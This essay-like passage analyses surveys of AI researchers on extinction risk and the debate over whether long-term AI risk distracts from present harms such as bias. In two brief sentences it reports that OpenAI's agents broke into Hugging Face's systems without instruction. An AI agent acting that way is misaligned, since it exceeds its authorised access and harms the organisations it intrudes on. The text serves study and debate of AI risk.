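A list of signatures leaves out everyone who refused to sign, ignored the letter or never saw it. OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees in 2025, so 1,100 signatures from several companies probably represent a minority of their staff. The others may have disagreed, or agreed but worried about their jobs. The AAAI panel has a similar weakness as evidence of what the field thought in 2009, because the association's president commissioned it and its members were not a random sample.

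People who choose to take part can differ greatly from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, surveyed before it began, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5 per cent on average. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 per cent and a median of 5 per cent. Self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the audience came from a different population, the wording differed slightly and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

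Interviews with insiders have the same problem. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published 12 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind at 10 per cent or more. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

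The same month, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Other experts disagreed in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thought an attempt to make a deadly virus with AI would probably fail, because one mistake in the sequence, temperature or order of steps ruins the result. Xing's objection covers only engineered viruses, and Khlaaf's more general one would count equally against a confident claim that AI is safe.

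Researchers can also misjudge their own colleagues. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked language-processing researchers for their own opinions and their guesses about everyone else's. Respondents were split almost evenly on the importance of AGI, and they greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues thought that scaling up current methods could solve practical problems. An insider's sense that opinion has shifted, like Selman's, is therefore weak evidence without a survey to support it.

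### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers almost the same questions four times. It writes to every author it can reach from a set of leading conferences and journals. In 2016 and 2022 it used the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal.

| Answers from | Researchers | Venues | What the question asked about | Median chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
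| 2016 | 352 | 2 | An "extremely bad" long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | The same | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | The same | 10% |

The 2016 results, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), show that much of the AAAI panel's scepticism remained. Half of the respondents thought Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29 per cent thought it was probably right. Even so, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

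AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announced the latest results in September 2026. It calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, since the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. According to Portfolio, the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies (10 per cent), then removed people they had invited by mistake. Of those who remained, 1,489 answered one of three versions of the question about extinction. Among them, 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

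### Support for safety research

The share of researchers who want AI safety to get higher priority rose from 47 per cent in the 2016 survey to 68 per cent in a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It was about 70 per cent in the 2023 survey, whose organisers wrote in a post reprinted by DailyAI that the answer "much more" was "way up since 2016". In the latest survey, 72 per cent wanted safety to get more or much more priority. Most of the rise therefore came before late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI risk became front-page news.

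Could the rise come from a change in who answers? Suppose that nobody's opinion changed between 2016 and 2023, but that supporters of safety research became keener to take part. To lift their share from 47 to 70 per cent, their willingness to answer, relative to everyone else's, would have had to grow by a factor of

(70/30) / (47/53) ≈ 2.6

Nobody has suggested a reason for such a large shift, and a different team had already found almost the same share by 2021. The rise is probably real, but it may have come from newcomers with different views rather than from many individuals changing their minds. The field has grown so fast that a large share of its researchers in 2024 had not yet entered it in 2016.

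The question also asks about safety research relative to its level at the time, and that level has risen. Safety made up about 0.5 per cent of papers at ten conferences in 2020 and 4 per cent in 2024. If researchers had wanted a fixed amount, such as 3 per cent, most would have stopped asking for more by the end of 2024. Since the share who want more hasn't fallen, either they now want a larger amount than before or they don't know how much the field already does. Both explanations are plausible, and the surveys can't distinguish between them.

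People may also have changed what they mean by safety. The 2021 survey described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which almost any engineer wants. By 2024 many researchers had seen chatbots give dangerous advice, and some of those who asked for more safety research may have been thinking of these failures rather than human extinction.

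### Estimates of extinction risk

Researchers' median estimate of the long-term risk stayed at 5 per cent from 2016 to 2023, although the wording of the question changed after 2016. It didn't change even between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 12 years earlier. Researchers apparently came to expect advanced AI sooner but did not come to see it as more dangerous.

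In the latest survey, AI researchers' mean estimate of long-term risk rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. The median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, but mostly because people tend to answer in round numbers. If almost nobody chooses a figure between 5 and 10, the median jumps from one to the other as soon as half the respondents answer 10 or more.

This small change could easily come from who answered. The number of replies fell by about a quarter between the two surveys, from 2,778 to 2,052, although the organisers wrote to about the same number of people. Suppose that 45 per cent of respondents had put the risk at 10 per cent or more in 2023. To raise that share to 51 per cent without any change of opinion, worried researchers would have had to become more willing to answer, relative to the rest, by a factor of only

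(51/49) / (45/55) ≈ 1.27

A shift of that size would be hard to detect. Another round with a median of 10 per cent or more would be better evidence that opinion has changed.

### Do the low response rates matter?

About 85 per cent of the people invited in 2023, and 90 per cent of those invited in 2024, did not reply. If people who worry about AI are more likely to answer, the surveys exaggerate how worried the field is. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano considered the case where worried researchers were three times as likely to answer. The true share who see at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster would then be about 20 per cent instead of 40. He thought an effect that large was implausible because the invitation described the survey as being about AI progress.

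AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's lead researcher, describes several precautions against a biased sample. The organisers pay respondents, send many reminders and don't mention risk in the invitation. In 2023, 95 per cent of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The organisers also looked up non-respondents and found that women had replied at about two-thirds of the average rate. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so these two gaps don't both bias the result in the same direction.

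AI safety enthusiasts can't have produced the 2023 survey's median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of extinction or similar. The most convincing evidence is that the median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had thought a little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents called the subject a particular interest.

The check doesn't rule out every bias. A researcher who thinks all forecasts of advanced AI are foolish might delete an invitation to discuss "the future of AI progress" without knowing that the survey covers extinction. The organisers also think the latest survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. So the surveys are better evidence about academics than about the people who build the largest models.

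### Do the questions create the concern?

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London think the framing is a bigger problem. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they object that AI Impacts treats researchers as experts who can predict the future, and asks them to put a number on a catastrophe it has chosen for them. They argue that such numbers hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

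Their own survey, from the summer of 2024, included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent gave answers about alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, followed by careless or inappropriate use and by misinformation. 87 per cent thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks.

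This survey also has a response problem. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 answers, or about 4 per cent. The 7.6 per cent response rate they report counts everyone who started the survey. They did not pay respondents, and they excluded about a fifth of completed surveys. AI Impacts points out most of this, but it runs a rival survey and so is not a neutral judge.

The two surveys took place within six months of each other, so the contrast can't come from a change of opinion over time. They asked different questions, and a person can see a 10 per cent chance of extinction at some unknown date and still worry more about fake videos in the next election. But extinction would be so much worse that someone who firmly believed in a 10 per cent chance would probably name it. The low share who did suggests that many researchers don't hold their estimates firmly, because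 nobody had asked them the question before.

Answers to two of the extinction questions support this. One asked about extinction caused by AI advances in general, and the other only about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI. The second is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet in the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median was 10 per cent for loss of control and 5 per cent for AI in general. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have had similar beliefs. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. This change in wording moved the median by as much as it rose from 2023 to 2024.

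Some critics also suspect that people say 5 per cent when they mean something far smaller. That might be true of many who gave low answers, but it can't explain the 26 per cent who put the risk at 25 per cent or more. News reports have also simplified the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* mentions headlines about a 5 per cent chance that AI "could wipe out humanity", but the question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which people might survive.

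The surveys are therefore a poor guide to the size of the risk, but they refute the old claim that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even if Christiano's threefold bias were real, about a sixth to a quarter of the field would still hold that view.

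### Why experts disagree

Field surveyed AI experts to find out why they disagree so much about the risk. Many were highly skilled in machine learning but had encountered few of the main ideas in AI safety. The experts who knew least about these ideas were the least worried.

One explanation is that the arguments are good and people find them convincing once they hear them. But causation could run the other way, because a researcher who thinks the subject is silly has little reason to learn its vocabulary. To separate these explanations, someone would have to explain the ideas to a random group of sceptics and see whether their estimates changed.

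Field's result can be true even though AI Impacts found that people who had barely thought about the social impacts of very capable machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent. People can think about those impacts without knowing the technical arguments, and two groups can share a median even if one has many more people with very high estimates.

### Concern and what researchers work on

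By 2021, when safety papers were still rare, about two-thirds of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give safety more priority. The number of safety papers rose sharply only in 2024, after the release of chat models gave researchers something to test. Lack of sympathy therefore can't have been the main obstacle, and researchers more likely lacked funding and problems they could study with their usual methods.

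Even in 2025, only about 6 per cent of conference papers were on safety, and almost none of those dealt with scheming or the control of a hostile model. The 72 per cent could still sincerely want more safety research, since researchers can support it without doing it themselves. The survey also asked which direction the field should move in, not how far. If the right share were 10 per cent, nine in ten researchers could support it and continue their present work.

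Concern about the risk has influenced where a few people work. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of recklessly racing to build systems they can't control. Nanda told Palisade that he stays at Google DeepMind because he thinks his work there directly reduces the danger, and that he would leave if he stopped believing that.

Concern about extinction has not led researchers to agree that AI should slow down, partly because many are both hopeful and afraid. In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent thought that machines able to do every task were more likely to have good results than bad. Nearly half of these optimists also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, according to AI Impacts. When the latest survey asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent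 the current pace and 34 per cent slower. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 per cent.

Those answers date from December 2024, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a slower pace. The Cybernews poll of October 2026 suggests that more researchers now want a slowdown. Playtech reports that nearly 40 per cent favoured slowing the most advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which is apparently about the same poll, says that over half favoured slowing or stopping it. About 64 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The poll had only 103 respondents, so each percentage could be off by about ten points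 even if the sample were random.

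## Does work on long-term risk take attention from present harms?

Some people make the opposite complaint, that long-term risk gets too much attention and the people AI already harms get too little. Experiments suggest that warnings about extinction don't make the public care less about present harms. It is much less clear whether such warnings have diverted researchers, money or legislation from those harms.

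In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They also claimed that talk of AI destroying humanity suits technology companies and hinders regulation. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) quote and answer the editorial.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace the worry that long-term risk takes attention from present harms to a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, published before ChatGPT existed. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence are easy to tell, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

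The complaint is that the scenarios are speculative, that they serve the companies that build AI, and that they displace work on present harms. Each of these claims can be true without the others. For example, the scenarios could be entirely speculative and still not displace work on present harms.

### Are the scenarios too speculative?

When Geoffrey Hinton warned about the dangers of AI in 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute asked people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if those who signed the statement thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres at once. Someone who expects the danger to come from later systems avoids this objection but has to explain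 why the work is urgent now. One possible answer is that the research may take 15 years.

Scenarios in which AI causes human extinction are still speculative, since no AI system has come close to doing so. But they are less speculative than in 2023, because OpenAI's agents have now broken into another company's systems without anyone telling them to.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more developed objection in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they compare AI to electricity and say they don't mean to understate its impact. They object to both utopian and dystopian forecasts because these treat AI as something like "a separate species". If they are right, AI could still transform most jobs, as electricity did, but gradually enough that people could correct many mistakes as they appeared and would have less need to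 solve problems in advance.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* replies that the conclusion doesn't follow, because a technology's effects can be gradual at first and abrupt later. This is logically correct, and the slow spread of today's products is weak evidence about a machine that could do most paid work. But the argument doesn't show that the later effects will be abrupt, and the comparison with electricity is at least based on history. A legal review in Jotwell adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't count against laws on deepfakes, misinformation, lost jobs or environmental damage. Someone who accepts their view therefore has a reason to move some attention from catastrophes to harms like these.

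### Do the warnings serve AI companies?

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) attack the whole project of building AGI. The acronym stands for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the movement to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and that many of the same discriminatory attitudes are still widespread in it. They say the movement produces systems that harm marginalised groups and uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability. On their view, the capabilities complaint and the safety complaint both come from this movement and are both mistaken.

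The history of an idea can't settle whether it is true. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, and their methods still work. Likewise, whether people could lose control of a very capable machine depends on the machine. The history is more relevant to who sets priorities, since people with similar backgrounds may overlook the same harms.

Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols. Charles Jones also suggests concentrating on narrow AI, though his aim is to lower the risk of extinction.

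In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues break the charge about company interests into steps. For the charge to hold, talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment or give technology executives more influence, and either effect would have to draw attention from present harms. They doubt most of these steps. They consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation for the investment, which may then have caused the fear. They accept that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from present harms, but they find that companies worry a good deal about immediate harms because these damage their brands.

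Companies haven't all taken the same side either. In 2023 Nick Clegg of Meta warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer challenges, and Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called the debate about extinction an absurd use of people's time. A company that wants to avoid strict rules on its most advanced models benefits if people think the danger is imaginary. So a company's financial interest is a reason to distrust its claims about risk, whichever side it takes.

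### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe?

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro object to how researchers and companies define AI safety. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats the well-off white man as if he represented all of humanity. They think the usual definition repeats this mistake by counting harm to some people as catastrophe and harm to others only as bias.

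Silva and Oduro draw part of their evidence from the safety frameworks in which AI companies say what would make them restrict a model. These frameworks mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing, employment or the courts. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale, which leads to an ethics committee review, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

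They also report that, of the 2,182 papers they counted as safety research, 8 mention race and none mentions Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly a result of their own rules, which usually classify work on social bias as ethics. The wording of the abstracts is better evidence because they coded it separately. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focus on race describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

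The most convincing examples are harms that safety methods cause. Several papers found that toxicity filters, or training meant to make models better behaved, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers framed this work as ethics research, so an engineer who reads only the safety literature could easily miss a fault in a safety tool.

Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not how severe the harm is. But they didn't measure severity, and extinction would kill Black people along with everyone else. Someone who ranked harms only by the number of deaths would put extinction first, whatever they thought about race. Max Tegmark argues this in an interview they quote, saying that other issues cease to matter once everyone is extinct. The frameworks also cover disasters far short of extinction, though.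 A cyberattack might do less damage than a biased algorithm that many hospitals use to decide who gets care, so severity alone doesn't explain what the companies leave out.

### What warnings do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether long-term risk takes the public's attention from present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

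Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductory texts, about either existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

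The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings, compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
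| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

After a correction for the number of hypotheses, only the two figures in the first row and the February figure in the second are statistically significant, and all three are increases. The only sign of distraction is May's fall of 0.42 points, which just missed significance. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. The June result has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so it is consistent with a fall of at most about 0.2 on a ten-point scale. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15, which would hardly matter even if it were real.

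Participants in every group of the June experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that public concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. If so, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

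The experiments can't show the effect of years of news coverage, because participants answered after reading only five headlines. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas editors have to divide limited space and funders limited money. Hoes qualified her conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

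Google searches from 2023 also suggest that concern about extinction took little attention from present harms, though this evidence is less reliable. After the wave of warnings that spring, people searched for most of the leading critics of present harms, and for their organisations, about as often as before or more often. In a statistical model, interest in extinction had a moderate negative effect on interest in copyright and hardly any effect on most other topics. But the model assumed that nothing outside it affected interest in both extinction and present harms, which is unlikely.

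### Did safety papers replace ethics papers?

At the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, the number of ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 between 2020 and 2025, and their share of all papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. The share of safety papers rose from almost nothing to more than that of ethics papers, while the shares of reliability work and general machine learning fell.

Silva and Oduro also say that ethics fell to 4.2 per cent at the machine-learning and language-processing conferences, but they don't give the earlier figure. Their totals imply an average of about 4.1 per cent there over the six years, so any fall was from a temporary peak.

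A steady share doesn't rule out displacement, because nobody knows what would have happened without the growth of safety research. Suppose the arrival of chatbots would have raised ethics to 8 per cent of papers, but safety drew away a quarter of those papers. Ethics would have ended at 6 per cent, as it did in 2025. It would also have ended at 6 per cent if it had been heading for 4 per cent and warnings about AI had drawn new researchers into ethics. Telling these cases apart would require finding out what the new safety researchers worked on before, or comparing universities that received safety funding at different times.

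### Two groups that seldom write together

Roytburg and Miller think the distraction argument helps keep the two fields apart. They also mention a complaint from the other direction, that calls for justice or inclusion are hard for engineers to turn into changes to a model.

One study measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research by looking at who wrote papers together, among 4,564 people with at least two papers on safety or ethics. It found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. The study's figures imply that this share would have been about half if the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

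The divide between safety and ethics research may also be smaller than it looks. More than half of the 4,564 authors had published work that matched both safety and ethics keywords. These authors are the most likely to connect the fields, but the calculation apparently leaves them out or assigns each of them to one field, because the two fields' collaboration percentages are consistent only if everyone counted belongs to one field or the other.

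Roytburg and Miller also say the connection depends on a small elite, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was 52.9 per cent. Most of this concentration would therefore appear in any network with a few very prolific authors.

Two groups that rarely collaborate may compete for the same grants or get their money from different places, so none of this is evidence that one displaces the other. According to *Studying People to Study AI*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh distinguish four kinds of relations between the groups: radical confrontation, disengagement, separate coexistence and "critical bridging".

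### How much safety research is about the future?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also question whether safety research is mainly about existential risk in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They searched two databases for AI papers with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in their titles, abstracts or keywords, and added papers connected to 11 influential ones. This gave 2,783 candidates, of which they kept 383 after reading them.

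They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, as when a classifier fails on corrupted data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, a category that includes theoretical work on superintelligent machines. They conclude that AI safety largely continues ordinary safety engineering in fields like aviation and medicine. They worry that tying the field to forecasts of extinction excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and provokes resistance from people who doubt those forecasts.

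This result is partly due to the search terms, because "robust" is a standard word in work on noisy data. The search also ended on 1 November 2023, before the sharp rise in safety papers. But scheming, control and similar topics are rare in the later conference counts, which supports the main point. If there is so little research on catastrophe, it can't have displaced much other research.

Even research on present systems may not address the people they harm. *Whose Safety?* reports that only 11 per cent of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. Making an image classifier more robust, for example, does not help a patient whom a biased algorithm passes over. If safety research competes with ethics for students and conference places, most of the competition probably comes from ordinary technical work on language models.

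### Policy and money

The evidence on policy consists mostly of examples. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight biased AI, warned that talk of hypothetical existential harms shifts resources and legislative attention. At the end of that month President Biden issued an executive order that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

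The British summit on AI safety in November 2023 fits the complaint better. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other national and international processes were better suited to addressing bias and misinformation, which is reasonable if those processes get enough attention. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

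Silva and Oduro see a similar shift in laws on advanced AI that California and New York adopted in 2025. A law about catastrophes displaces a law about present harms only if legislators would otherwise have passed the second one. Silva and Oduro note that political attacks on anything associated with diversity and inclusion may also contribute to the neglect of present harms. Those attacks would threaten research on racial bias even if nobody had worried about extinction.

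Grants to critics of present harms grew in 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, raising its annual support from about $114,000 to $443,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations may have planned some of this before the warnings, and the figures end just as safety funding began to grow quickly.

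Even a widening gap between work on long-term risk and work on present harms wouldn't prove that the first took attention from the second, because the two fields have different funders. Coefficient Giving also supports work on global health and farm animals, so its money for AI safety may have come at the expense of those causes.

### Replies from people who put long-term risk first

The usual reply to Nature's editors is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. The title of a later version of Price and Connelly's article, *Big bang, low bar*, summarizes this argument. The probability threshold can't be so low that every imaginable catastrophe meets it, but AI researchers' own estimates of the risk are high enough to meet a reasonable one.

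*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* recommends assuming that claims of distraction are false unless someone shows otherwise, and cites Hoes and Gilardi as having disproved this one. The citation goes too far, since Hoes and Gilardi tested only what the public thinks. More plausibly, some kinds of work address both present harms and long-term risk. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. For example, a regulator with the staff and legal power to inspect a model for discrimination could also inspect it for dangerous abilities.

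*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) draws a stronger connection, arguing that the social and political effects of existing AI can make other existential risks worse, even without any superhuman machine. For instance, misinformation might weaken the response to a pandemic. This would make some work on present harms valuable even to someone who cared only about extinction. The paper leaves the probabilities of these effects to later research, so it is unknown how valuable that work would be.

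People who put long-term risk first can also accept that it displaces some work on present harms, and defend this. If the next researcher would do more good on long-term risk, moving someone there from present harms is an improvement. The same reasoning supports the opposite move if the long-term work is hopeless or the danger imaginary. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent may therefore accept a good deal of displacement, while someone who puts it near zero will object to any, and better data on papers and grants won't settle that disagreement.
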